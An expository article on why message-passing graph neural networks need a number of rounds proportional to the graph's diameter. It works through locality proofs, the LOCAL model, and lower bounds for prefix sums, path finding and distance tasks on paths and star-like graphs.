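# Why message-passing graph neural networks need as many rounds as the graph is wide

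## How message passing works and how far a node can see

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes and edges, where each edge joins two nodes. It can represent a molecule, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges, or a social network, with people as nodes and friendships as edges. Each node has a label, a short list of numbers such as a code for the type of atom. The model computes an output for every node or a single output for the whole graph. Researchers use these models for tasks such as drug discovery, recommendation and weather forecasting.

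Most graph neural networks work by message passing. Each node holds a state and repeatedly updates it using the states of its neighbours, the nodes it shares an edge with. One update of all the nodes is a round, or layer, and the number of rounds, L, is the network's depth. Information therefore moves one edge per round.

How much this matters depends on the graph's diameter, D, which is the largest distance between any two of its nodes. The distance between two nodes is the number of edges on a shortest path between them. Five nodes in a row have diameter 4, and six nodes in a ring have diameter 3. The graphs below are connected, so every distance is finite, and n is the number of nodes.

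### The update rule

Egressy and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks with Precomputed Node Features*, write the rule in a form that fits most architectures. With $x_v$ for the label of node v, N(v) for its neighbours and $h_v^{(t)}$ for its state after t rounds,

$$h_v^{(0)} = x_v$$

$$a_v^{(t)} = \text{AGGREGATE}\big(\{\!\{\, h_u^{(t-1)} : u \in N(v) \,\}\!\}\big)$$

$$h_v^{(t)} = \text{UPDATE}\big(h_v^{(t-1)},\, a_v^{(t)}\big)$$

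The double braces mark a multiset, an unordered collection that can contain repeats. AGGREGATE might be a sum, a maximum or an average. UPDATE is usually a small neural network, and training adjusts its weights. All nodes use the same functions. After the last round, a readout turns each node's final state into an output for that node, or combines all the states into one output for the graph.

The simplest version replaces each state with the sum of itself and its neighbours' states. Here it is for two rounds on five nodes in a row, with arbitrary labels:

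| | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| label | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| after round 1 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| after round 2 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 22 | 16 |

If we change the label of v5 from 5 to 9 and run the two rounds again, the last row becomes 12, 18, 28, 30, 24. The states of v3, v4 and v5 change, but those of v1 and v2, which are four and three steps from v5, stay the same. After two rounds, the state of v3 is $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3 + 2x_4 + x_5$, where each coefficient is the number of ways that label can reach v3 in two rounds, if it may stay in place during a round. The state of v1 is $2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$, which does not include $x_4$ or $x_5$.

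### Why L rounds reach L steps and no further

Nothing in that example depended on the choice of a sum. Call everything within L steps of a node (nodes, edges and labels) its ball of radius L. Then the following holds for every message-passing network:

After L rounds, a node's state depends only on its ball of radius L. If a node v in one graph and a node v′ in another have identical balls of radius L, the network gives them identical states after L rounds.

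The proof is by induction on L. When L = 0, the ball is just the node and its label, and the state is that label. Suppose the claim holds for L − 1 rounds. The state of v after L rounds depends only on the states of v and its neighbours after L − 1 rounds. By assumption, each of those states depends only on the ball of radius L − 1 around its own node. Every neighbour is one step from v, so all these smaller balls lie inside the ball of radius L around v. If that ball is identical to the one around v′, UPDATE receives identical inputs at the two nodes and returns identical results.

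The conclusion holds for any AGGREGATE and UPDATE functions, even if they differ from round to round, use attention or gates, have unlimited width, and are trained perfectly on unlimited data.

Maruyama (2026), in *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning*, proves the same limit for a wider family of architectures and applies it to the simple task of copying the label of a node p to the output of a node q. If p and q are more than L steps apart, no network with L layers can even approximate this. Suppose labels lie between 0 and 1. If the label of p changes from 0 to 1 and the rest of the graph stays the same, the output at q does not change, so it is off by at least one half in one of the two cases.

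After r rounds, a node knows slightly less than the full ball of radius r around it. Cruciani, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Is a LOCAL algorithm computable?*, define exactly what the node can gather, and they leave out any edge whose two ends both lie at distance r. For example, after one round, a node in a triangle has heard from both its neighbours, but it cannot tell that they are joined to each other until the second round.

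A network can get around this limit in two ways, both of which bring in distant information without passing messages. The first is a readout over all the nodes. Loukas (2019), in *What Graph Neural Networks Cannot Learn*, points out that if nodes have distinct names and the readout is powerful enough, one round is enough for any task with one output per graph, because the readout can reconstruct the graph from each node's list of neighbours. He leaves such readouts out of his analysis for that reason. The second is preprocessing. Before the first round, Egressy and Wattenhofer compute a position for every node from the shortest-path distances across the whole graph and add it to the node's label. The labels in a node's ball of radius L then contain some information about nodes far outside it.

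### Balls, views and identifiers

A node cannot always use all the information in its ball. AGGREGATE receives states without their senders' identities, so a node cannot tell whether two messages originally came from the same distant node or from two different ones. In the five-node example, v1's state after two rounds contained $x_1$ twice, because v1 had kept it and v2 had sent it back, and nothing marked the returned copy as v1's own label.

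Without unique names, a node can gather only its view. The view of depth L is a tree with the node at the root, its neighbours beneath it, their neighbours beneath them, and so on for L levels, with each node's label written wherever that node occurs. The root appears again among its neighbours' neighbours because a walk may turn back. Identical balls always give identical views, but different balls can also give the same view. For example, in a triangle and a ring of six nodes, with the same label everywhere, every node has two neighbours, so every view is a tree in which each node has two children, down to any depth. Yet a ball of radius 2 holds three nodes in the triangle and five in the ring.

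A network is anonymous if its nodes have no distinguishing names. For anonymous networks, the same induction shows something stricter, that a node's output after L rounds depends only on its view of depth L. Two nodes with the same view must therefore have the same output.

The Weisfeiler-Leman test is the standard tool for working out which nodes a message-passing network can tell apart. All nodes start with the same colour, or with colours that stand for their labels. In each step, two nodes get the same new colour exactly when they have the same current colour and the same multiset of neighbours' colours. To compare two graphs, the test repeats this on both until no further splits occur, then counts the nodes of each colour. If the counts differ, the graphs differ in structure; if they match, the test is inconclusive. An anonymous message-passing network uses the same information in each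 round, so it cannot distinguish nodes or graphs that the test does not.

The comparison covers what a network can tell apart but not how many rounds it needs. *How Hard Is It for Message-Passing GNNs to Simulate One Step* (Cui, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that even one step can take many rounds. Each new colour must be the same for equal pairs anywhere in the graph and different for unequal ones, which requires coordination between distant regions when the number of colours is limited. On some graphs, a network with one fixed set of weights needs a number of rounds that grows with the diameter to perform a single step without error. If many colours are available and a small chance of error is acceptable, random hashing can perform the step in one round.

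Giving each node a unique label, called an identifier, removes the ambiguity. A node that receives "node 7 is a neighbour of node 12" along two routes can recognise that both messages describe the same edge, and can reconstruct its ball from the messages. Loukas notes that natural labels also work, provided that no two nodes within reach of one another share a label.

Egressy and Wattenhofer expect a network that relies on node identifiers to need far more training examples, perhaps exponentially more, because the same graph of n nodes can be numbered in n! ways. Loukas trained networks to decide whether a graph contains a ring of four nodes, using four kinds of starting label. With no labels, or with only each node's number of neighbours, the network failed even on its training graphs. With identifiers that stayed the same from graph to graph, it solved the task exactly. When he reassigned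 the identifiers for each graph, the network could not learn to generalise.

### LOCAL and CONGEST

Computer scientists studied this kind of computation in networks of processors connected by cables long before anyone trained a graph neural network. Dana Angluin proved the first impossibility results for anonymous networks in 1980. In *Locality in distributed graph algorithms* (1992), Nathan Linial gave every processor its own identifier and unlimited computing power, but allowed it to collect data only from within distance t in t units of time. Moni Naor and Larry Stockmeyer studied the same question in 1993. In the resulting model, called LOCAL, rounds are synchronous, all nodes run the same algorithm, and messages between neighbours can be any size. CONGEST, which Loukas credits to David Peleg's 2000 textbook, is the same model but limits each message to b bits.

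LOCAL is locality in pure form. Ghaffari, in *Distributed Graph Algorithms*, observes that any algorithm with t rounds amounts to a function from a node's surroundings within t steps to its output, and that the converse also holds: if such a function solves the problem, so does some algorithm with t rounds. Cruciani and colleagues use this as their definition. A node looks at its ball of radius t and either commits to an output or lets the ball grow by one. (They also show that it can matter whether the function has to be computable. For one problem they construct, the answer shifts the number of rounds from about log n to at least about √n when nodes have no bound on n. The induction above holds either way.)

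The number of rounds needed to colour a path so that neighbouring nodes differ depends heavily on how many colours are allowed. With two colours, it is proportional to n, the number of nodes. With three colours and a path whose edges have a direction, Ghaffari gives it as ½ log\* n, up to a constant, where log\* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm before the result drops to 1 or below. For n = 2^65536, log\* n is 5.

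Ghaffari leaves the lower-bound proof for two colours as an exercise. Suppose two nodes u and v on a path are so far apart that their balls of radius L do not meet. If we move a node from the far end of the path to a position between the two balls, neither ball changes, so u and v keep their colours. But the distance between them has grown by one, and with only two colours, nodes at an odd distance must have different colours and nodes at an even distance must have the same colour. The algorithm is therefore wrong on one of the two paths. This argument works as long as L is below roughly n/3.

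### When D rounds are enough

Loukas proved that the LOCAL model and message-passing networks with identifiers have the same power, provided that the functions inside each layer can compute anything a Turing machine can. For every LOCAL algorithm there is a network whose states match the algorithm's round by round, and for every network there is such an algorithm. A LOCAL node may use its incoming messages in any way, while a node in Loukas's version of the network adds them up first. In principle, this does not make the network less powerful, because messages can be encoded before the sum so that the update can recover the whole multiset.

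From the equivalence he derives a positive result. A message-passing network can compute any computable function of a connected labelled graph if four conditions hold together:

- every node has a unique identifier;
- the message and update functions are Turing-complete in every layer;
- there are at least D layers;
- the width, meaning how many numbers a state may hold, is unlimited.

The proof is an algorithm in which each node keeps a list of edges and, in every round, merges its neighbours' lists into its own. After D rounds every list contains the entire graph, and each node can compute the answer by itself. The count of D rounds assumes that each node's list starts with its own edges. In a ring of five nodes, which has diameter 2, a node that starts with only its own identifier still lacks the opposite edge after two rounds and cannot rule out a ring of six. A third round supplies the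 missing edge.

Maruyama gives a more explicit construction for a graph that is fixed in advance. Each node's state has a separate slot for every node of the graph, and each round sums each slot separately. In the five-node example, v3 after two rounds would hold the five numbers $x_1, 2x_2, 3x_3, 2x_4, x_5$ instead of their sum, 24, and dividing by the known coefficients would recover the labels. After D rounds every node has every label, but the size of each node's state grows in proportion to the number of nodes. Maruyama notes that without source labels or some substitute for them, ordinary message passing cannot approximate every function that respects the graph's symmetries, however many rounds it runs.

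These results establish which networks exist, but training may not find them. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) partly closes that gap by proving that a graph neural network can learn to execute any LOCAL algorithm exactly, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The training set need only grow linearly with the size of states and messages and quadratically with the largest number of neighbours any node has. However, the theorem assumes an ensemble of infinitely wide networks, unlike those used in practice.

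### What a lower bound rules out

Depth is the one of Loukas's four conditions that the induction proves necessary for any task that depends on distant labels. Designers of most networks fix a depth L before training. If the right answer at one node can depend on a label at any distance, then for any such L there is a graph with diameter above L and two labellings of it that are identical within L steps of that node but require different answers. The network gives the same answer at that node for both labellings, so it is wrong on at least one.

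This limit describes the worst case. The same network can still be right on every graph of diameter L or less, and on many larger graphs where the deciding labels are nearby. Its scores need not be low either. If the two labellings are equally common and the answer is yes or no, the network can still be right half the time at the node in question, and it may always be right at nodes nearer the deciding label. Nodes also differ in how many rounds they need. On the five-node path, the middle node is within two steps of every other node, and only the two ends need four rounds.

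*Flood and Echo Net* (Mathys, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) states that message-passing networks must execute "at least O(D) rounds" to solve certain tasks on graphs of all sizes. The intended bound is Ω(D), which means at least some constant times D. O(D) means at most some constant times D, and a fixed number such as 5 satisfies that too, so the sentence taken literally excludes nothing. Ghaffari's remark that any problem is solvable in O(D) rounds uses the symbol correctly, since it is an upper bound.

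### Out of reach, indistinguishable, or too much to carry

When a network gives a node the wrong answer, the information it needed may have been too far away. If two inputs differ only in something more than L steps from a node, a network with L rounds gives that node the same output for both, because everything within L steps is identical. This is usually called under-reaching. More rounds can fix it, as can added edges that bring the distant node closer, but identifiers, extra width and better training cannot.

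In other cases the difference lies inside the ball, but the views are the same. For example, an anonymous network cannot mark exactly one end of the unlabelled five-node path. The whole graph is within four steps of either end, but v1 and v5 are mirror images with the same view at every depth, so the network marks both or neither, however many rounds it runs. Breaking the tie requires something extra, such as an identifier or a distinguishing label.

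Finally, even when two views differ, a node's state may be too small to record the difference. A state of 64 numbers at 32 bits each holds 2,048 bits. Identifying one of 1,000 nodes takes 10 bits, so a plain list of 3,000 edges, with two nodes each, takes 60,000 bits, and the state fills up long before the list merging in Loukas's proof is complete. If a task requires different answers for more combinations of distant labels than a state has possible values, some combinations that need different answers must end up in the same state. The proof avoids this problem by assuming unlimited width. Loukas's lower bounds, derived from CONGEST, show that with limited width some tasks need many more rounds than the diameter. Over-squashing is the broader term for cases where much distant information has to pass through few edges or small states, and the network fails or the information's influence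 is too faint to learn from.

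## Prefix sums on a path

Adding up bits along a path is a task in which distance is the only obstacle. Take a path of n nodes, v1 to vn, with a mark on v1. Each node holds a random bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the other bits. Node $v_i$ must output the sum, modulo 2, of all the bits from v1 up to and including its own:

$$y_i = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_i \pmod 2$$

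In other words, the answer is 1 if the path has contained an odd number of ones so far, and 0 otherwise. Here are two inputs on six nodes that differ only in the first bit:

| | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bits, first input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| answers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bits, second input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| answers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

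Changing the first bit changes every answer. But v4, v5 and v6 are more than two steps from v1, so a network with two rounds gives each of them the same output for both inputs.

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues used this task to test whether networks trained on short strings of bits can handle longer ones. Their networks were convolutional, so each layer updates every position from itself and its two immediate neighbours. This is message passing on a path, except that a convolution can treat the left and right neighbours differently. In *Learning Graph Algorithms With Recurrent Graph Neural Networks* (2022), Grötschla, Mathys and Wattenhofer turned the strings into graphs. A graph doesn't distinguish a node's left neighbour from its right, so the mark shows which end to count from. The sum is modulo 2 because, as Mathys and colleagues explain,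 ordinary sums would grow with the path, and networks have great difficulty with numbers outside the range they trained on.

A simple procedure solves the task in n − 1 rounds. At the start, v1 takes its own bit as its answer. In each round, any node that has no answer yet but has a neighbour with one adds its own bit to that neighbour's answer. The answers spread along the path by one node per round and reach vn in round n − 1. A node never has to choose between its neighbours, because the one on the marked side gets its answer first. Each state needs to hold only the node's bit and its answer, which is 0, 1 or still missing, so six values are enough for a path of any length. The procedure also needs no identifiers. So if a network with fewer rounds fails, the cause is not indistinguishable nodes or limited message size.

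### One missing bit makes the answer a coin toss

Mathys and colleagues prove that a node does no better than random guessing if even one bit in its sum is out of reach. Suppose $v_i$ is more than $L$ steps from $v_1$. The $2^n$ possible inputs form pairs that differ only in $x_1$. After $L$ rounds, $v_i$ gives the same output for both inputs in a pair, because $x_1$ lies outside its ball of radius $L$. The correct answers for the two inputs are opposite, so $v_i$ is right on exactly one of them. Since all inputs are equally likely, $v_i$ is right with probability 1/2.

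The last node, vn, is n − 1 steps from v1, and this distance is the diameter of the path. A network with n − 2 rounds or fewer therefore gives the right answer at vn only half the time, while the procedure described above is always right with n − 1 rounds.

This lower bound is stronger than the one the general argument for depth gives, which guarantees only that each network of fixed depth gives a wrong answer on some input, possibly a very rare one. Here, every network with too few rounds is wrong at vn on half of all inputs, so the bound holds on average as well as in the worst case.

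Identifiers and extra width do not help here, as with any under-reaching. Even if each node received its exact position and the length of the path, the two inputs in each pair would still differ only in $x_1$. Random numbers do not help either, because the pairing works for every draw, as long as the draw does not depend on the bits.

Partial information does not help either. On a path of 100 nodes, if $v_{100}$ has received every bit except $x_1$, its chance of being right is one half, the same as if it had received only its own bit.

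All this depends on the bits being fair. If each bit were 1 with a probability of only 1%, a node missing one bit could assume it was 0 and be right 99% of the time. More generally, if each bit is 1 with probability p, the sum of k missing bits is even with probability

$$\frac{1 + (1-2p)^k}{2}$$

With p = 0.01 and 94 missing bits, this is about 57%. Even when the bits are this biased, most of the advantage disappears once enough of them are missing.

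### The best possible score with L rounds

The coin-toss result also gives a ceiling on the accuracy of any network with a fixed number of rounds. The calculation here is not from Mathys and colleagues, but it needs only their result and some counting. On a path with more than L nodes, the first L + 1 nodes are within L steps of v1 and can all be right. Each of the other n − L − 1 nodes is right half the time. The expected node accuracy, meaning the share of nodes with the correct output, is therefore at most

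$$\frac{(L+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(n-L-1)}{n} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{L+1}{2n}$$

With five rounds and ten nodes, the first six nodes can be right and, on average, two of the other four will be, for a score of 0.80. With 100 nodes, the first six can be right and, on average, 47 of the other 94 will be, for a score of 0.53.

Mathys and colleagues trained a five-round Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) on this task, using paths of ten nodes, and then tested it on longer paths. GIN is a standard design that can in principle distinguish any graphs that the Weisfeiler-Leman test can. Graph accuracy, in the last column, is the share of paths on which the network labeled every node correctly.

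| Nodes | Ceiling on node accuracy | GIN, node accuracy | GIN, graph accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The network came within 0.02 of the ceiling on ten nodes and matched it to two decimal places on the longer paths. Mathys and colleagues remark that it struggled to fit even the training data. The ceiling explains this, because no network with five rounds could have done much better except by memorising particular training paths. Nine rounds would have been enough for ten nodes, but the GIN became unstable in training beyond five.

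They also calculated a ceiling for their own design, the Flood and Echo Net, which sends messages outwards from a starting node and back again. When it starts from one random node on a path of 100 nodes, the ceiling is 75.75%, and the trained network reached 75.39%. In both cases, the trained network came close to the best result possible with the information available to it.

Graph accuracy drops much faster than node accuracy because a path counts as correct only if every node is right. On a ten-node path, four nodes are out of reach of v1. If the predictions at those nodes were independent guesses, all four would be right on one path in 16, or about 0.06, which is close to the GIN's 0.07. In principle, coordinated guesses could do better. If all four predictions were calculated by treating the sum of the first four bits as even and adding the later bits correctly, they would either all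 be right or all be wrong. Graph accuracy would then be 0.5, with node accuracy still at 0.80.

However its nodes coordinate, a five-round network on a 100-node path can get every output right for at most one input in 256. The eight nodes v7, v19, v31 and so on, up to v91, are spaced 12 steps apart, and none of them can receive any of the eight bits $x_1, x_{13}, x_{25}, \dots, x_{85}$. If we fix all the other bits, the outputs of these eight nodes are fixed too. The eight hidden bits can still take 256 combinations, each of which requires a different set of answers at the eight nodes, and only one of those sets can match the fixed outputs.

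### Enough rounds do not guarantee the right answer

A network can also fail on long paths even when it has enough rounds. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained fixed-depth convolutional networks on 32-bit strings, and the networks got more than 99% of new 32-bit strings right. On 40-bit strings, where the last position needs at least 39 layers, the networks with 40, 44 and 48 layers got only 22% to 25% right.

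Adding more layers helped only somewhat. Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained networks with 132, 264 and 528 layers. The best results were 53% on 40 bits and 27% on 44 bits, and neither came from the deepest network. Every position could receive every bit it needed, so under-reaching did not cause these errors. The networks had learned something that worked for 32 bits but not for longer strings. Recurrent networks, which reuse the same layers as many times as needed, got over 90% of the longer strings right.

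By contrast, the missing rounds alone account for the GIN's score on 100 nodes. But scores on larger graphs often reflect both missing rounds and a failure to generalise, and an experiment has to be designed to separate the two. *Graph Hierarchical Recurrence for Long-Range Generalization* (2026) separates them in a related task, in which each node must output its distance from a source node. The training data contain distances of up to 21 steps and the test data distances of up to 40, while the ordinary networks in the comparison have enough rounds to cover 30. Their errors between 22 and 30 steps must therefore come from a failure to generalise, while errors beyond 30 may also come from under-reaching.

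Schwarzschild and colleagues also used dilated filters, which combine positions further apart and skip those in between, to extend their networks' reach without changing the depth. With these filters, they could fit strings of N bits using fewer than N layers, which they note is impossible with ordinary filters. The effect is similar to adding long edges to a path, and with suitable edges prefix sums take only about log n rounds. The bound of n − 1 rounds applies when messages travel only along the path's own edges.

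### When part of the input is enough for a good guess

Many other tasks on the same path also need n − 1 rounds in the worst case. Suppose the last node must output one of the following:

- the OR of all the bits, which is 1 if at least one bit is 1;
- the majority, meaning whichever bit value is more common;
- the maximum, where each node holds a random digit from 0 to 9 instead of a bit.

For each of these, the first label decides the answer on some inputs. It decides OR when all the other bits are 0, majority when the other bits are evenly split, and the maximum when all the other digits are 0. A network that is right on every input must therefore carry information from v1 to vn, as it must for the sum modulo 2.

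The table gives the last node's best possible chance of being right on a path of 101 nodes, again calculated directly. This node has received only the last six labels after five rounds, and all but the first label after 99.

| Task | After 5 rounds | After 99 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum modulo 2 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Majority | 58% | 96% | 100% |
| OR | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 100% |
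| Maximum | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 100% |

The differences come from how often the missing labels matter. After 99 rounds, the sum modulo 2 always depends on $x_1$, while the majority depends on it only if the other 100 bits split exactly 50 to 50, which happens about 8% of the time. The node guesses wrong in half of those cases, or about 4% of the time overall. For OR, $x_1$ matters only if the other 100 bits are all 0, which practically never happens. The maximum is almost as easy to guess, because at least one of 101 random digits is a 9 in all but about 2 cases in 100,000, so the node can output 9 without having received one.

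A network can have a high average score on a task that it provably cannot solve. Consider the prefix version of OR, in which every node outputs the OR of the bits from v1 up to itself. A five-round network can compute the correct answer at the first six nodes and output 1 at all the others. Any of these later nodes is wrong only if every bit up to and including its own is 0, so the network makes a mistake only on paths that begin with seven zeros. On average, it gets 127 out of 128 random paths entirely right, whether they have 100 nodes or a million.

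The worst-case bound still holds, since on a path of zeros the answer at $v_n$ depends on $x_1$ and takes $n - 1$ rounds to compute. But in a test set of 1,000 random paths, the five-round network would fail on only about eight. If each path had 100 nodes, a five-round network for the sum modulo 2 would be expected to get at most four of the same 1,000 paths entirely right.

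## Path finding and distances on star-like graphs

In the prefix-sum task, the node at the far end of the path lacks the value of a distant bit. In *Learning Graph Algorithms With Recurrent Graph Neural Networks*, Mathys and colleagues study two other tasks, in which a node instead lacks the position of a distant mark.

In path finding, the input is a tree (a connected graph without cycles) with two marked nodes. Exactly one path connects any two nodes in a tree. Each node must output 1 if it is on the path between the marked nodes, which includes the marked nodes themselves, and 0 otherwise.

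In the distance task, the input is a connected graph with one marked node, the source. Each node must output whether its distance to the source is even or odd. Using the parity keeps the outputs in the same range on graphs of every size, as the sum modulo 2 did.

Neither task has random bits. Apart from the marks all labels are the same, so distant parts of a graph can look exactly alike.

### The star-like graph

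Mathys and colleagues prove a lower bound for both tasks with one family of graphs. Each graph has a centre node with k paths of equal length, called legs, attached to it. For example, a graph with three legs of eight nodes each has 25 nodes. We label the legs A, B and C and number the nodes outwards, so A1 is next to the centre and A8 is the tip of leg A. The tips of two different legs are 16 steps apart, so D = 16.

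In the path-finding example, the centre and A8 are marked, so the path between them consists of the centre and all of leg A. A4, B4 and C4 are each four steps from the centre and four steps from the tip of their own leg. After three rounds, the state of A4 depends only on A1 to A7, which are seven unmarked nodes in a row with A4 in the middle. The states of B4 and C4 depend on identical rows in their own legs. An anonymous network therefore gives all three nodes the same output after three rounds, although only A4 is on the path.

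In the distance task, only the centre is marked. The three halfway nodes compared earlier would all have the correct answer "even" here, so Mathys and colleagues replace some of them. They use the halfway node on even-numbered legs and the node one step further out on odd-numbered legs. In the example, these are B4 on the second leg, and A5 and C5 on the first and third.

| Task | Node | Ball of radius 3 | Correct output |
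|---|---|---|---|
| Path finding | A4 | A1 to A7, no marks | 1 |
| Path finding | B4 | B1 to B7, no marks | 0 |
| Distance | A5 | A2 to A8, no marks | odd |
| Distance | B4 | B1 to B7, no marks | even |

After three rounds, the only information from A8 that has reached A5 is A8's starting label. That label doesn't include the number of neighbours, so A5's state doesn't yet reflect that A8 is a tip with only one neighbour. If a designer adds this number to the labels, as many do, the balls of A5 and B4 match only up to radius 2, and the argument covers two rounds instead of three.

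If each leg has length ℓ, the diameter D is 2ℓ and the halfway node is ℓ/2 steps from both ends of its leg. Any network with fewer than ℓ/2 = D/4 rounds therefore fails. Mathys and colleagues state the result for any number of rounds that grows more slowly than D, since such a number falls below D/4 once D is large enough.

The distance task doesn't need the separate legs. A plain path is enough, because B4 and B5 also have matching balls and opposite answers. On a long path with the source at one end, all nodes more than L steps from both ends have the same view, while the correct answers alternate between even and odd. The network gives all these nodes the same output, so it is wrong on about half of them.

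In path finding, the error can be much smaller. After three rounds, the nodes at positions 1 to 4 match across the three legs, and at each position two of the three correct answers are 0. A network that outputs 0 at all twelve nodes is wrong on A1 to A4. It must also output 0 at A5, which is on the path, because A5 has the same view as B3. Each has a mark three steps away in one direction and three unmarked nodes in the other, and the two marks look the same. The network is therefore wrong on five nodes but can be right on the other 20 of the 25, or 80%. With 100 legs, it would still be wrong on only five nodes out of 801.

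### Comparing the centre's neighbours

The halfway nodes give a weak bound because both ends of the leg come within reach after four rounds. A1 and B1 give a stronger one. With the marks still on the centre and A8, A1 is on the path and B1 is not. Both are one step from the centre and receive its mark in the first round, so only the mark on A8 can separate them. That mark is seven steps from A1 and nine from B1.

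After six rounds, the ball around A1 contains A1 to A7, the centre, B1 to B5 and C1 to C5. The ball around B1 contains B1 to B7, the centre, A1 to A5 and C1 to C5. Swapping the letters A and B turns one ball into the other, including the marks, so the network needs at least seven rounds. For legs of length ℓ, the bound is ℓ − 1, or D/2 − 1, which is almost twice the earlier bound of D/4.

### Moving the mark

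All of these proofs compare two nodes in the same graph, and they stop working once nodes have identifiers. If the nodes of leg A are numbered 1 to 8, for example, a network could produce the correct output for this input without any rounds, by outputting 1 at the centre and at every node numbered 8 or lower.

For networks with identifiers, we can compare the output at A1 on two inputs that differ only in the position of the second mark, which is at A8 in the first and B8 in the second. The correct output at A1 is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. The second mark is seven steps from A1 in the first input and nine in the second. With six rounds or fewer, the output at A1 depends only on the part of the graph within six steps of A1, which is the same in both inputs, identifiers included. The network therefore gives the same output at A1 for both inputs and is wrong on one of them.

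This again gives the bound D/2 − 1, for networks with identifiers and any width. The bound would hold even if every node started with a map of the whole graph except the mark that moves.

A different choice of marks raises the bound by one, to D/2. If the first mark is on A1 and the second is on either A8 or B8, the path between them runs through the centre only when the second mark is on B8. With A8, it stays inside leg A. Both tips are eight steps from the centre, so seven rounds are too few for the centre to receive the information that separates the two cases.

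For the distance task, the same argument gives a lower bound close to the diameter. On a path of n nodes, D = n − 1. If the source moves from v1 to v2, the correct answer at vn changes because its distance to the source drops from n − 1 to n − 2. With D − 2 rounds, the ball around vn contains only v3 to vn, which excludes both sources, so the task needs at least D − 1 rounds. On six nodes, for example, v6 is five steps from v1 and four from v2, but its output after three rounds is the same whichever of them is the source.

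If the network must output the distance itself and not just its parity, the error can be large. Suppose the source may be anywhere on the path. After L rounds, vn has the same state whether the source is L + 1 steps away or D steps away, so the network outputs the same number in both cases. That number is off by at least (D − L − 1)/2 in one of them. For five rounds on a path of 100 nodes, this is 46.5 steps.

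Comparing two nodes is still useful because it shows that an anonymous network fails on one particular input, while moving the mark shows only that the network fails on one of two. Unlike moving the mark, it can also show that no number of rounds is enough, as it did for the two ends of the unlabelled five-node path.

### Breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford

Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores a graph outwards from a starting node, solves the distance task in at most D rounds. As message passing, it works like this:

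1. The source starts with the value "even", and all other nodes start blank.
2. In each round, every blank node that has a neighbour with a value takes the opposite value.
3. Nodes that already have a value keep it.

A node at distance t from the source gets its value in round t. At that point, all its neighbours with values are at distance t − 1, so they have the same value. Three possible values per node are enough, and the nodes need no identifiers. The procedure takes D rounds, one more than the lower bound of D − 1. If D is known in advance, the last round can be skipped, because any node still blank after D − 1 rounds must be at distance D.

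Often the edges of a graph have lengths, such as the travel times on a road map, and the task is to find the shortest total length from the source to each node. The Bellman-Ford algorithm solves this by repeatedly improving an estimate at every node. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, point out how closely it matches message passing. The source starts with the estimate 0 and every other node with a number β larger than any possible distance. In round k, each node v computes

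$$d_v^{(k)} = \min\big\{\, d_u^{(k-1)} + w_{uv} \;:\; u \in N(v) \cup \{v\} \,\big\}$$

where $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between u and v, and $w_{vv} = 0$. In other words, AGGREGATE adds each neighbour's estimate to the length of the connecting edge and takes the minimum, and UPDATE keeps the old estimate if it is smaller. After k rounds, $d_v^{(k)}$ is the length of the shortest route to v that uses at most k edges.

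Take a ring of four nodes s, a, b and t, where s is the source. The edges s–a, a–b and b–t have length 1, and the edge t–s has length 10.

| | s | a | b | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | β | β | β |
| after round 1 | 0 | 1 | β | 10 |
| after round 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| after round 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Node t gets a wrong estimate in round 1 and the correct one only in round 3, although the graph's diameter, counted in edges, is 2. When edges have lengths, Bellman-Ford can need more rounds than the diameter because the shortest route may use many short edges. On a ring of n nodes with one very long edge, it takes n − 1 rounds, while the diameter is about n/2. A network with identifiers and unlimited width could avoid the extra rounds by collecting the whole graph in about D rounds, but with short messages even approximate distances can take far longer on some graphs.

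### Messages from the leaves

For path finding, Mathys and colleagues describe a procedure that starts at the leaves, the nodes with only one neighbour. A leaf without a mark cannot be on the path, so it can report this to its neighbour, which may then be able to rule itself out too. Their version is for the Flood and Echo Net, where one of the marked nodes is the starting point and the reports travel back towards it. For an ordinary message-passing network, a slightly different version works:

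1. All nodes start as "in".
2. In each round, an unmarked node switches to "out" if at most one of its neighbours is still in.
3. When no more nodes switch, those still in are the path.

Nodes on the path never switch, because each one either carries a mark or has two neighbours on the path that also stay in. All other nodes eventually switch. Removing leaves from a tree leaves a smaller tree, so the process can stop only when every remaining leaf carries a mark, and a tree whose only leaves are the two marked nodes is the path between them.

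On the example star, with marks on the centre and A8, the tips B8 and C8 switch in round 1, B7 and C7 in round 2, and so on until B1 and C1 switch in round 8, so the procedure takes D/2 rounds. It can be slower on other trees. If the marks are on v1 and v2 at one end of a long path, the nodes switch one at a time from the other end, and v3 switches only in round D − 1.

With wide enough states, D/2 rounds (rounded up) are enough on every tree. A tree has no rings, so a node can work out its whole ball from its view, without identifiers. If both marks are in the ball, the node can tell whether it is on the path between them. Otherwise, some mark is more than D/2 steps away, behind one of the node's neighbours. Since no two nodes are more than D steps apart, everything behind the other neighbours is less than D/2 steps away, so it is in the ball. If the other mark is on the node itself or behind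 one of those other neighbours, the node is on the path. If not, both marks are behind the same neighbour and the node is not on the path.

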